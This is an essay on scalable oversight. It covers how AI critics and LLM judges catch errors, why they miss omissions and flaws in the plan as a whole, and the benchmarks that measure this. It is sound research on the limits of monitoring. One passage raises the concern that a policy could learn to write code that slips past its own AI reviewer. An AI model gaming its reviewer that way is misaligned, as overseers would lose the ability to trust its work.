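# Omissions, overall quality and long-range consequences in AI-assisted evaluation

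## What do AI critics check, and what have they been shown to add?

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Developers train AI assistants using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. (Researchers call the system being trained or evaluated the policy.) This method depends on raters being able to tell good work from bad. A rater who has ten minutes to judge a summary of a long article, or who has never used the software library that a program calls, will sometimes reward an output that only looks right, and the policy then learns to produce more like it.

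In assisted evaluation, a person judges an AI output with help from another AI system. Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, repeats this process. Developers train an assistant on a task that people can judge, people use the assistant to judge harder work, and those judgements train the next system, which may itself be a better assistant. The scheme works only if judging the help is easier than judging the work, as Saunders, Yeh and colleagues explain in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They give the example of a bug in a program, which may take a day to find but usually takes much less time to confirm once somebody has pointed to the line.

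So the natural form of help is a criticism. A critic is an AI system that takes a question and an answer and writes a criticism pointing to a flaw in the answer. Saunders and colleagues also trained their models to judge whether an answer has any flaw and whether a given criticism is valid and helpful. The human supervisor only has to judge the criticism.

The authors justify the scheme with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they need. Treat the person as a checker with limited computing power and the model as a solver without limits. A person who can only demonstrate solutions can teach a model only what the person can already do. A person who checks finished answers gets further, to problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to verify. Add a critic and the person gets further again, because the standard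 for an answer becomes

accept A as an answer to Q if there is no critique C that the person would recognise as valid.

Each further layer of critics, who criticise the critiques, adds another level. The analogy also shows that the scheme assumes a good answer is one without a recognisable criticism, so a fault that nobody can turn into such a criticism does not count against the answer.

### One plan, nothing wrong in it

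AI critics mostly make local criticisms, meaning that each one concerns an identifiable part of the output and a reader can check it largely on its own. This is partly by design. Saunders and colleagues told the people who wrote their training examples to keep each critique to a single issue and to avoid broad ones like "This answer could be better".

An invented example shows what an AI critic can miss. A hospital group has too many patients hurt in falls and asks an AI system for a research plan. The plan is to fit the beds on six wards with pressure sensors that sound an alarm when a patient gets up, and to compare the number of falls in the year before with the number in the year after. The sample-size calculation is right, the statistical test suits count data, the sensors exist and are priced correctly, and the ethics forms are the correct ones. A critic that checks the plan line by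 line finds no problems, because each line is correct.

It is still a bad plan. It has no comparison wards without sensors, so a drop in falls could just as well come from a new staffing rule. This is an omission, something the output lacks but its purpose required. The plan also studies the wrong question. The group wanted fewer injuries, and most of its serious injuries happen in bathrooms, to patients who were never meant to stay in bed. This is a failure of whole-output quality, which is how well the output as a whole serves its purpose, including its strategy and how its parts combine. Two years later, the nurses have come to rely on the alarms and stopped their night rounds, half the wards have muted the alarms because they go off so often, and falls are above the old level. This is a long-range consequence, an effect of acting on an output that appears only after the evaluator has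 judged it.

If the plan had given the wrong sample size, that would have been an error of commission, meaning something present in the output is wrong, and a critic could have quoted the line. The plan's other faults are harder to show, to varying degrees. A critic can state that there is no control group, and anyone who knows how such studies work can confirm it by reading the plan. To see that the plan asks the wrong question, a critic needs to know what the hospital wanted and where its patients get hurt, and the plan may mention neither. On the day of approval, nothing in the document shows the problem with the night rounds, so a critic could only forecast it.

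### Eight critiques beside a summary

In the founding experiment with trained critics, Saunders and colleagues, then at OpenAI, hired contractors (labellers) to write questions about short stories, Wikipedia pages and web articles. Each question asked for a summary of one aspect of the text. They then trained language models to imitate human-written answers and critiques. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game.

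The experiment used longer passages, up to roughly three thousand words, and three kinds of summary: one by the model, one by a labeller who worked honestly, and one by the same labeller with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other labellers then wrote as many criticisms as they could. They worked alone half of the time and otherwise saw eight critiques from the model (fewer if some were duplicates), which were sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was and could be adopted with a click.

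| | Alone | With model critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model summaries in which the labeller found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques that the author of the misleading summary judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Overall, the labellers wrote about 50 percent more criticisms when they had help. That alone proves little, since a labeller shown eight ready-made criticisms may accept bad ones. The misleading summaries were included to rule this out. The labellers who wrote them recorded the flaws they had planted and later checked whether other labellers had found them. With help, the share of planted flaws found rose from 27 to 45 percent. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the gain is about two and a half times its own standard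 error if the two are independent. The share of criticisms that were valid barely changed. The labellers were therefore finding more real flaws, although even with help they missed more than half of the planted ones.

Most of the additional criticisms were minor, but the number of major and critical ones rose too. The labellers also sorted their criticisms by kind. The largest increase was in coverage, the category for relevant information that the summary leaves out, so in this experiment the critic helped people most with omissions. Accuracy critiques rose modestly. Some of the planted flaws were also omissions. The instructions suggested leaving out important details that are easy to overlook, as well as including statements that contradict the text, so the 45 and 27 percent figures cover both kinds of flaw.

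The reason is probably that people can check the source passage for whatever a summary has left out. In one version of the data collection, the researchers asked labellers to support each critique with a highlighted quotation, from the summary for an accuracy critique and from the passage for a coverage critique. Such a highlight is a witness, a short piece of evidence that lets an evaluator confirm a claimed flaw, and the passage can provide one even for an omission. The setting may also have made the critic look slightly better than it was, because labellers were instructed to read only as much of the passage as they needed, while the model had all of it as input. The hospital plan comes with no passage that contains the missing control group, so the evaluator has to work out what the plan should include, which is much harder for both people and models.

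The task was easy, taking a labeller ten minutes at most per summary, and the paper warns that a good result here might not carry over to work that people find very hard to judge. Nothing in the experiment required judgement beyond human ability. The critic had also learned by imitating critiques from the same pool of labellers, so it was unlikely to raise a point that none of them would have thought of. Human-written critiques were still substantially more helpful than the model's.

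An appendix describes an earlier experiment on judging overall quality, in which the team used critiques to help people choose between two summaries. The standard was the pooled choice of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques improved the choices by a statistically significant amount, but the small improvements from model-written critiques were within the noise. The team dropped the design because it needed too much labelling. They went on to measure flaw-finding instead, partly because they expected an effect to show most easily there.

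They also describe a limit in principle, which is that some questions may have no simpler sub-question to hand to an assistant. For example, working out how to solve climate change soon requires answers to complex economic questions, and those may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. The night rounds raise the same problem, because somebody has to predict what nurses will do about an alarm over two years, and it is not obvious that checking such a prediction is any easier than making it.

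### Ranking an answer and saying what is wrong with it

The second half of the same work asks whether a model can put into words everything that its own judgement of an answer draws on. Discrimination is telling good answers from poor ones, for instance by giving each a score for how likely it is to contain a flaw. Critique is stating the flaw. Saunders and colleagues wanted both on one scale, and did it like this:

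1. Have the model write two answers to the same question.
2. For discrimination, keep the answer that the model scores as less likely to be flawed.
3. For critique, have the model write a criticism of each answer, have a person rate how valid and severe each criticism is, and keep the answer that comes off better.
4. Have people rate the quality of the answers kept by each method.

On summaries, the answers that the model picked by score were better than the ones people picked with the help of its criticisms, and the difference stayed about the same from the weakest of the five models to the strongest. The two methods should have picked equally good answers if the criticisms carried all the information behind the scores.

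The same model wrote the critiques and gave the direct scores, after training on both tasks together, so the gap in results cannot come from the discriminator having seen more than the critic. The critique method even had an advantage, because a person removed the bad critiques before they counted. Showing people eight critiques of each answer instead of one improved the result, but it still seemed to fall short of the direct score. In a separate test on pairs of one honest and one misleading summary, the researchers generated increasing numbers of critiques of each summary and used the model's own helpfulness score for the best critique to decide between the two. Accuracy rose with the number of critiques, then appeared to level off below what the direct score achieved.

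The model's score, then, reflects something that its written criticism leaves out. On an optimistic interpretation, this is knowledge of quality, perhaps a sense that a summary misses the point, that can't be reduced to a single complaint. Similarly, people can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph at a glance but would struggle to explain how. If this interpretation is right, a supervisor who relies on written criticism misses some of the information the model could provide, likely including information about the quality of the output as a whole.

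Saunders and colleagues point out that a model's score could rank summaries well even if the model had not noticed any flaws. Different labellers wrote the example summaries, some more carefully than others, and a model might recognise a writer's style and guess that this writer's work tends to have flaws. The study also measured quality by the judgement of labellers, who had overlooked a lot in the main experiment. Results were mixed on puzzles with a known right answer. The score did better than the critiques on a logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading-comprehension questions, and on most of the puzzles the difference may have been shrinking as models grew. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the gap depends on the task, and that they cannot say whether it will close in general. The data also do not show what the score reflects that the critiques leave out, so it is only a guess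 that the missing part concerns strategy or completeness.

Critiques can, however, in principle reveal faults that a score learned from human labels would miss. Suppose a kind of security hole exists that no programmer has yet discovered. Human labels of "safe" and "unsafe" code cannot teach a discriminator to spot it, because the labellers cannot spot it either. A critic that learned to predict which complaints people would confirm might still describe the hole, and a programmer who read the description could check it. This works only for faults that people can confirm once they have read about them, which again favours local faults.

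### Comments pinned to lines of code

Two years later, OpenAI trained a critic to review code instead of summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4, with reinforcement learning from human feedback instead of imitation. In each critique, CriticGPT quotes a piece of the answer, comments on the problem in it, and repeats this for the next piece.

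Training and testing the critic required code with known bugs, so contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written. They described the bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code on whether they mentioned the planted bug, whether they covered every clear and severe problem, and whether they invented problems or complained about trivial ones. The planted bug gave raters something definite to agree on, and they agreed less when they compared critiques of code without one.

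CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool OpenAI used for ChatGPT, reported a median of five years of Python experience, and spent about fifty minutes on each example. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one 63 percent of the time. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly non-code, that a first rater had marked as flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a person re-examined the answer using the critique, and in 24 percent of those cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The comparison is loose, because the people with critiques saw only answers the critic had flagged, but it suggests that ordinary ratings miss many faults.

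The price is invented problems. The more claims a critique makes, the likelier it is that one of them hits the bug, and the likelier that another is imaginary. McAleese and colleagues made this trade adjustable. Their system generates many candidate critiques for an answer and keeps the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + (length modifier × number of quoted passages).

A larger modifier makes critiques longer and more comprehensive, but also adds more false claims. People working with the critic did better than the critic alone at any setting, because their critiques were about as comprehensive and contained fewer false claims. The researchers did not know which balance between comprehensiveness and accuracy is best for training a policy, since finding out would have required separate data collection and training for each setting. They did not train a policy on assisted ratings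 at all, and they acknowledge assuming that better bug-finding would lead to better training.

Each comment in these critiques must quote a passage, and something missing from the code has no passage to quote. A critic can still flag an omission by quoting a nearby line, such as the function that should check its input and doesn't. Some of the bugs may well have been omissions of this kind, since a contractor could plant a bug by deleting such a check. However, none of the ratings separates omissions from other bugs, and "comprehensive" describes how much the critique covers, not how much the code does. The paper also lists as limitations that the snippets were short and included no multi-file projects. Real bugs can spread over many lines of a program and "may not be simple to localize or explain", and the paper did not investigate that case.

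### Critics at work in 2025 and 2026

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of Codex, its coding system. They regard CriticGPT as a model for simpler tasks that was not fit for everyday use. Earlier reviewers mostly saw only the lines a programmer had changed, sometimes with a little context. The Codex reviewer can read all the project's files and run code. In OpenAI's tests, this access led the reviewer to find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. The reviewer can also use the rest of the project to critique a single change, for example by checking whether a line that is correct in itself breaks code in another file.

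By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, as well as every change inside OpenAI. Authors responded to 52.7 percent of its comments by changing their code. The team chose deliberately to say less and be right more often, on the view that programmers switch off a noisy reviewer. A comment is worth making, in their formula, when

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

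is high. This is sensible for bugs. It is less kind to the sort of remark that the hospital plan needed. "You are solving the wrong problem" takes a lot of work to check, and the reviewer can seldom be sure of it, so two of the terms count against it from the start, and only a very large saving could make up for them.

In her November 2025 talk, also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says that the reviewer often has to guess what the developer intended. Its comments can also be hard to check. OpenAI hired very experienced engineers to assess them, and they found this difficult on code that was not their own. Trębacz had the same difficulty even with her own code. More than once she thought a comment was wrong and discovered only after an hour of digging that it was right. She also warns that a team guided by deployment metrics may favour what it can measure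 over what matters.

The recall test in the written post measures how many real problems the reviewer catches at different levels of computation, using comments from an earlier reviewer that people had confirmed. The reviewer recovered a large share of these problems, even with little computation. But the test doesn't include problems that neither the earlier reviewer nor any person had noticed, so missing them could not lower the score. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that the test also cannot credit new findings. They report that fewer merged changes have needed bug fixes afterwards, but give no figure. This is a measure of consequences, though not very distant ones, and it doesn't show whether the changes were worth making. They also raise a concern about training, that a policy might learn to write code that gets past its own reviewer.

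*Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a current OpenAI guide for developers that recommends the GPT-5.5 model, has the reviewer look for problems of correctness, performance, security and maintainability. This scope is wider than plain bugs, because maintainability is partly a judgement about the future. The reviewer still posts each finding as a comment beside the code it concerns.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt outside code to test whether critics find the *right* flaw. It contains five sets of long answers to hard questions in medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and surgery, and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar. In most of these sets, experts recorded what the flaw was or where it was for every flawed answer. A critic has to say whether an answer is flawed and name the same flaw as the expert.

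The kinds of fault this collection can measure depend on how the flaws were produced. For the mathematics set, a model rewrote a correct solution as numbered sentences, introduced an error into one, and recorded which. For the science set, experts with relevant training polished deceptive solutions until a layperson with internet access might believe them. They were instructed to give each solution a clear and unambiguous "first error" on which other experts would agree. Reviewers of the legal, surgical and Lojban answers marked each sentence that was illogical, untrue or misleading. The medical exam set is less restrictive because the errors are a model's own and practising clinicians described in free text what was wrong with the reasoning. They could therefore mention something the model never considered, but such remarks are not counted separately. All the sets focus mainly on errors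 bad enough to produce a wrong final answer, so the collection would mostly exclude answers that are correct but incomplete or beside the point.

Within those bounds, critics do well. The conference version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) added newer models, the latest from May 2025. On the medical questions, the best model named the flaw specified by clinicians in 80 percent of flawed answers, compared with 34 percent for a single clinician. At least some models again showed a gap between recognizing that an answer is flawed and naming the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at distinguishing flawed solutions from sound ones, but worse than both at naming the error. Part of the shortfall in naming may come from the scoring, because another model decided whether two descriptions meant the same flaw, and even experts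 do not always agree on that.

The hardest items in the collection were explanations that correctly judged whether a program works but used faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40 percent of them, and the human experts in 26 percent. These figures are uncertain because agreement among the experts was low. Still, an examination of the failures showed that both models and people tended to miss subtle errors in arguments whose conclusions were right.

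## How well do people and models notice what is missing?

The hospital group's plan doesn't mention comparison wards, so a reader has to think of them unprompted. An omission can therefore be hard to find, yet easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small proof that missing entries in a list can be harder to find than wrong ones. In the proof, a question has several acceptable answers, which together form a set S, and a reviewer must check a drafted list D. The reviewer can name any candidate and ask a perfect judge whether it belongs in S. Asking about each entry in D is enough to find every wrong one. To find a missing entry, the reviewer has to name a candidate outside D, and there may be far too many to try. If two versions of S differ only in one answer outside D, the judge's replies are the same for both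 unless the reviewer names that answer, so the reviewer cannot tell whether D is complete.

The proof applies to people as well as machines, but it doesn't rule out finding an omission, which takes only one good idea. Certifying that no omission remains requires either a search through everything that might belong or outside information about the full set. Even that information may not be enough to repair the list. For example, a reviewer who knows that there are six right answers can see that a list of five is short without knowing what to add. For an open-ended output such as a research plan, nobody has S to begin with. The hospital group therefore learns something definite if a critic points out the missing comparison wards, but much less if the critic raises nothing.

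Omissions also account for much of what goes wrong in AI answers. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six language models' medical answers separately for harm by omission and harm by commission. Claude Opus was the judge and also one of the six models. It had the lowest average score for harm by omission, but that score was still higher than any model's average for harm by commission.

### Deleted lines

A reviewer who has the complete text at hand does not need to think of anything, only to compare. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave language models exactly this task. They took poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They deleted about one line in ten and gave the model both versions, with a request to list what was missing. (In the poetry version, a student has recited a poem from memory and wants to know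 which lines they skipped.) The score was

F1 = 2 × (deleted lines the model named) / (all lines the model named + all deleted lines),

which reaches 100 percent only if the model names every deleted line and nothing else.

The best of the fourteen models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71 percent, and GPT-4o averaged 42 percent. No model scored above 40 percent on the code changes. These low scores are surprising because a simple program that compares the two texts would solve every task. Reasoning raised scores by only about 8 percent in the two models that the researchers ran with and without it, and it added about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, which is more than the two texts together usually contained.

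Models noticed insertions much more easily than deletions. When Fu and colleagues added lines from the Harry Potter books to the poems and code, at the same rate as they had deleted lines, the three models they tried scored about 99.5 percent on poetry and at least 86 percent on code. The comparison is not quite fair, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a poem or a program by its content alone. An extra line in the style of the poem would have been a harder test.

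The researchers' explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer (the type of neural network behind these models) draws on other parts of its input. The network finds relevant text by matching against a key that each piece of text supplies, and a deleted line leaves no key. To test this explanation, the researchers put the words "missing line" in angle brackets wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67 to 83 percent and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40 to 62. The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where the gaps are, which would help any reader, with or without attention of this kind.

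The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which matters for supervision because most outputs will have only a few gaps. Fu and colleagues suspect that neighbouring deletions are easier to list because the model can continue copying the original. The way F1 is calculated may also explain part of the effect, since each false alarm lowers the score more when fewer lines are missing.

These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores may not reflect those of current models. The benchmark tests only surface deletions and gives the model the original text for comparison. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that solving it would not show that a model can spot a skipped step in an argument or a missing piece of evidence. Even when models recognise that a question lacks necessary information, they may still give a definite answer, according to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention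 Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026).

### Judging one word and listing them all

Chen and colleagues tested later models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, alongside smaller open models. They were interested in models that write answer keys, tests and scoring criteria for other systems, which requires them to produce a complete set of right answers themselves.

Their simplest task gives the model 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one condition the model answers yes or no for one word at a time, and in another it lists every word that fits. Both conditions require the same knowledge. In a third, run only on the three smallest models, the model writes the rule as a line of code and a computer applies it to the words. A short program computes the correct answers, so the answer key cannot be incomplete. The figures are F1 scores, from 0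 to 1, and the number after each Qwen model is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Lists all the words | Judges one word at a time | Writes the rule as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.259 | 0.599 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.405 | 0.657 | 0.978 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.475 | 0.761 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.483 | 0.769 | |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning off | 0.673 | 0.932 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 0.881 | 0.961 | |
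| GPT-5.1, reasoning on | 0.976 | 0.984 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 0.964 | 0.999 | |

Without reasoning, every model was better at judging than at listing. Bigger Qwen models made better lists, but the gap between listing and judging was the same at 72 billion parameters as at 14 billion. Part of the difficulty was in writing out the words, and the smallest model often listed words that were not in the prompt. When the researchers had models tick boxes beside the words instead, their listing scores improved but stayed well below their judging scores.

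The last column and the last two rows greatly narrow the claim. A model that can write the rule almost perfectly clearly has the information needed to determine what belongs on the list. With reasoning on, the gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.1 and nearly disappeared for Opus, probably because a model with room to write can go through the words one by one, which it was already good at. So the weakness on this task is limited to models that write out a list in a single pass, and a developer can easily avoid it by turning reasoning on.

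This works because somebody has supplied a compact rule. No such rule generates all the synonyms of a word, or everything that a good research plan should contain. Writing software tests is in between, because the model has a description of what the program should do but must work out the details. Chen and colleagues asked models to write tests from such descriptions and then ran programs known to be correct against them. The Qwen models recognised correct programs fairly reliably, with F1 between 0.74 and 0.90, yet their own tests accepted only 19 to 42 percent of the correct ones. Reasoning cut the gap between judging and test-writing from 0.27 to 0.10 for Opus but did not help GPT-5.1. Most of the faulty tests expected the wrong result from a sensible input, and some enforced requirements that were not in the description. These mistakes show that a model can define acceptable work too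 narrowly but, unlike a forgotten synonym, they are only indirect evidence that it overlooks things.

### Answer keys with two words gone

In the experiment closest to the critic's job, Chen and colleagues gave models somebody else's list to correct. They took 240 definitions from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, along with the words that fit each definition. A reviewing model received the correct list of words, the list with two wrong words added, or the list with two correct words removed. It could then delete words and add others.

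| Reviewer | Planted wrong words caught | Removed words restored | Right words struck out, per correct key | Words added, per correct key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

The two smaller models caught wrong entries six or seven times as often as they restored missing ones. They did add words, as the last column shows, but rarely the missing ones. The largest model restored more than a third of the missing entries, but it also added an average of more than five words to keys that needed none. Some of those additions may have been good, because WordNet lacks some synonyms, but a person relying on this model as a reviewer would have to check them all.

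The reviewers also introduced new omissions. The keys had only three to eight words, and the smaller models struck out about two right words from each correct key. Even a reviewer that struck out only wrong words would not fill any existing gaps, so repeated criticism and deletion tend to make lists more accurate without making them more complete.

Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in a school-testing system they ran, where models drafted answer keys for fill-in-the-blank questions and a later stage checked the drafts for faults. Of the errors that a commercial evaluator later found in the answer keys, 316 were omissions and 33 were wrong entries. The evaluator repeated its own verdict on failed items only a quarter of the time, so the ratio is not very reliable, though omissions may still have outnumbered wrong entries.

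A stronger reviewer looks better at first. GPT-5.1 caught 86 percent of the planted wrong words in the WordNet keys and restored 57 percent of the missing ones. But it also proposed additions to 84 percent of the keys that were already complete. On the lists with a mechanical rule, where it had all 15 words in front of it, it caught 94 percent of wrong entries and restored 64 percent of missing ones, with additions to 54 percent of complete keys. To correct for this eagerness, Chen and colleagues subtract the second kind of figure from the first:

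detection above false alarms = share of planted errors fixed − share of correct keys given the same kind of edit.

On the rule-based lists, this leaves 0.30 for wrong entries and 0.09 for omissions. The omission figure is too small to distinguish from zero, and on WordNet it is −0.27.

This correction seems too harsh because it compares restoring a particular missing word with adding any word at all. GPT-5.1 could not have restored more than half of the missing synonyms in English by luck, so it clearly knew many of the words that belonged. But it could not tell a complete key from an incomplete one, so a suggested addition was very weak evidence that anything was missing. For a supervisor, the suggestions are worth reading one by one where a person can check them, but they are nearly worthless as a warning that a key is incomplete.

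Asking the same model repeatedly did not fix its omissions. Chen and colleagues had each Qwen model write ten varied lists per question and pooled them, but the pool contained at most 55 percent of the right answers. When each model then judged the words in its own pool, the result was no better overall than a single list. The models judged their own doubtful candidates badly, although they had judged the researchers' candidates well.

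### Training a model on an incomplete key

An incomplete key can also do damage after the review, if developers train a model on it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for instance against a key, and rewards the model if the answer passes. If a correct answer is missing from the key, the model gets no reward for giving it.

Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-14B write keys for 2,400 WordNet definitions. The keys contained only about half of the words that WordNet lists. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model twice to supply one word for a definition, once with these keys and once with WordNet's own, and kept everything else the same. After training on the model-written keys, 72.6 percent of its answers were in WordNet, compared with 91.1 percent after training on WordNet's keys. Training on the model-written keys gave the lower score in all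 six pairs of runs, and the average loss was 18.5 points. The loss was larger for models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters, at between 23 and 32 points over three pairs of runs each.

The comparison favours WordNet's keys because the test scored answers against the same list that one of the two models had trained on. A second experiment removes this problem by asking for numbers between 1 and 100 that satisfy a condition, such as being divisible by 3 or by 5, so that a program can list every right answer. The model-written keys were also much better, containing 93 percent of the right numbers. The loss shrank to 1.9 points but again appeared in all six pairs.

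Most of the 18.5-point loss probably came from rewarding wrong answers rather than from omissions. About a quarter of the answers that the model-written WordNet keys rewarded at the start of training were wrong by WordNet's standard. The keys lacked half the right words, but only about 12 percent of the trained model's correct answers went unrewarded, because the model mostly gave common words, which the keys contained. The authors had predicted that training would push out right answers missing from the key, but this did not happen, at least within one short training run. The experiment therefore shows that flawed keys do harm, but leaves open how much of that harm comes from omissions. Unusual right answers are presumably most at risk, which would matter more in research than in a vocabulary exercise.

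In neither experiment would the developer have seen the loss from inside the training run. Scored by its own key, the model was improving.

### Mechanics and physicians

Psychologists studied whether people notice omissions long before anyone asked this about AI. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used a type of diagram that engineers draw to work out how a system might fail. Their tree showed why a car might not start, with main branches such as the battery, the ignition and the fuel system, and a last branch for "all other problems". One group saw the full tree and estimated how many of 100 imagined cars that would not start belonged under each branch. Another group saw a tree with several branches removed.

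If people had kept the missing causes in mind, the "all other problems" branch should have grown by as much as the removed branches would have received, but it did not. Fischhoff and colleagues found that both students and experienced mechanics were insensitive to what was missing. Mechanics know that ignition systems fail, but they did not apply that knowledge when the diagram left ignition out, much as GPT-5.1 could recognise a word that it had not listed.

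Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three explanations for the effect. People may not think of causes that the tree leaves out (availability). They may be unsure which remaining branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), in which case part of the effect comes from how the experimenters drew the tree. Or they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). The last explanation would be especially worrying for AI outputs, which tend to look thorough.

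Physicians seem to do better than models at noticing omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a review task, physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors, though similar rates could still mean that they caught few of either. Fox and colleagues take the result as a sign that failing to notice omissions is characteristic of machine judges and not of review in general. One experiment is weak support for that conclusion, especially since there is reason to expect omissions to be harder to catch. *For the record*, a narrative review of AI-drafted clinical notes, interprets the simulation studies differently and suggests that omissions may be particularly difficult for clinicians because they have to recognise what isn't there.

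If the result holds, I think the difference from the fault tree comes more from the task than from the reviewers being physicians. The people in the car experiment were asked to estimate frequencies, not to look for gaps, while a reviewing physician is looking for faults from the start. Clinical notes also follow a familiar pattern, so a reviewer can recognise that the allergies are missing. Errors of commission in a note are harder to see than a wrong word in a list of synonyms, because a wrong dose can look normal unless the reviewer knows what the patient takes. When both kinds of error require a comparison with something outside the note, errors of commission lose much of the advantage of having words to quote. The labellers in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, who had the source passage beside them, likewise raised many more coverage criticisms once they had a critic's help.

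Having the source does not seem to be enough for models, though. AbsenceBench gave models the full source, and they still missed omissions. Fox and colleagues gave model judges the transcripts behind clinical notes, and the judges were still close to chance at detecting omissions. People and models may miss things for different reasons, so human and model reviewers could help each other. Neither has a source to compare the hospital plan with. An experienced trial designer would probably ask about comparison wards out of habit, as a physician asks about allergies, but no such habit leads anyone to ask whether the injuries happen in bed or in the bathroom.

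It can also be hard to tell whether an omission is a fault. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes that found six omissions and one invented procedure. The researchers then checked notes that six physicians had written by hand for the six cases with omissions, and 21 of the 36 left out the same item as the AI draft. They conclude that the missing items were probably not very important. That may be right, but the physicians may also have tended to forget the same things.

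## Can an omission be turned into a specific check?

A presence check is a closed question asking whether one named item is in the output, such as "Does this plan have comparison wards?" An evaluator can answer that in a minute, whereas "Is anything missing from this plan?" gives no hint of where to look. Using word lists, Chen and colleagues showed that models can judge a named item much more reliably than they can think of it, so replacing the open question with many closed ones should help. Somebody still has to name the items, and there are three main ways to do it.

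If the output reports on a source, such as an article or a conversation, the evaluator can list the facts in the source without looking at the output, drop the ones that don't matter, and then check the output for each remaining fact.

If there is no such source, the evaluator can write a rubric, which is a list of often weighted criteria for scoring an output. Before reading the output, they work out what any good answer would need, turn each need into a yes-or-no question, and decide how much each question should count. This order matters because a reader who starts with a fluent plan may assume it covers the whole subject, as the mechanics did with the shortened fault tree.

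The evaluator can also have a second person or model do the same task independently. The evaluator then lists what this rival output includes that the original lacks, and checks whether the original needed each item. For example, if a rival hospital plan left six wards without sensors, a critic could quote that line when asking whether the original plan should have done the same.

### Notes with one fact removed

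The best evidence is about checking a text against its source. Ambient scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. No clinic can have people check every draft, so companies use an LLM judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. Fox and colleagues, who build commercial evaluation tools, tested whether these judges can find omissions.

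They needed notes with a known gap. Two public collections pair consultations (acted or simulated) with notes written by clinicians, but these notes turned out to be poor answer keys. A model auditor with a strict standard found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in all 98 of them, and on average 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. The researchers therefore built their own key:

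1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing any note.
2. Three model critics audit the list for unsupported facts, trivia, important gaps and information that did not come from the transcript.
3. A model repairs the clinician's note until it agrees with the list. This is the clean note.
4. The researchers remove one fact from the clean note, and two models from different families confirm that the fact is gone and that the note still reads naturally.

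Removing a fact completely was hard because the clean notes stated about a third of their facts in more than one place. When the researchers tried to delete every trace of a fact, 44 percent of the attempts failed the final check, so they also built notes that keep a fragment of the fact or a full restatement of it. The finished set has 298 omission pairs, each with a clean note and a flawed version of it, and 202 control pairs in which the flawed note contains something added or altered. The main tests used 293 of the omission pairs and all the controls.

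The judge scores each note separately, and the researchers then compare the two scores:

paired discrimination = share of pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × share of ties.

The main judge was GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Its eight versions differed in whether it looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. Guessing gives 0.5. The versions reached 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

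In a clinic, the judge must assess each note without a complete copy to compare it with. None of the eight versions flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete notes while keeping false alarms to 10 percent, the limit the researchers considered tolerable. The versions that flagged the most notes caught about 40 percent of those with omissions, but also flagged 32 percent of the complete notes.

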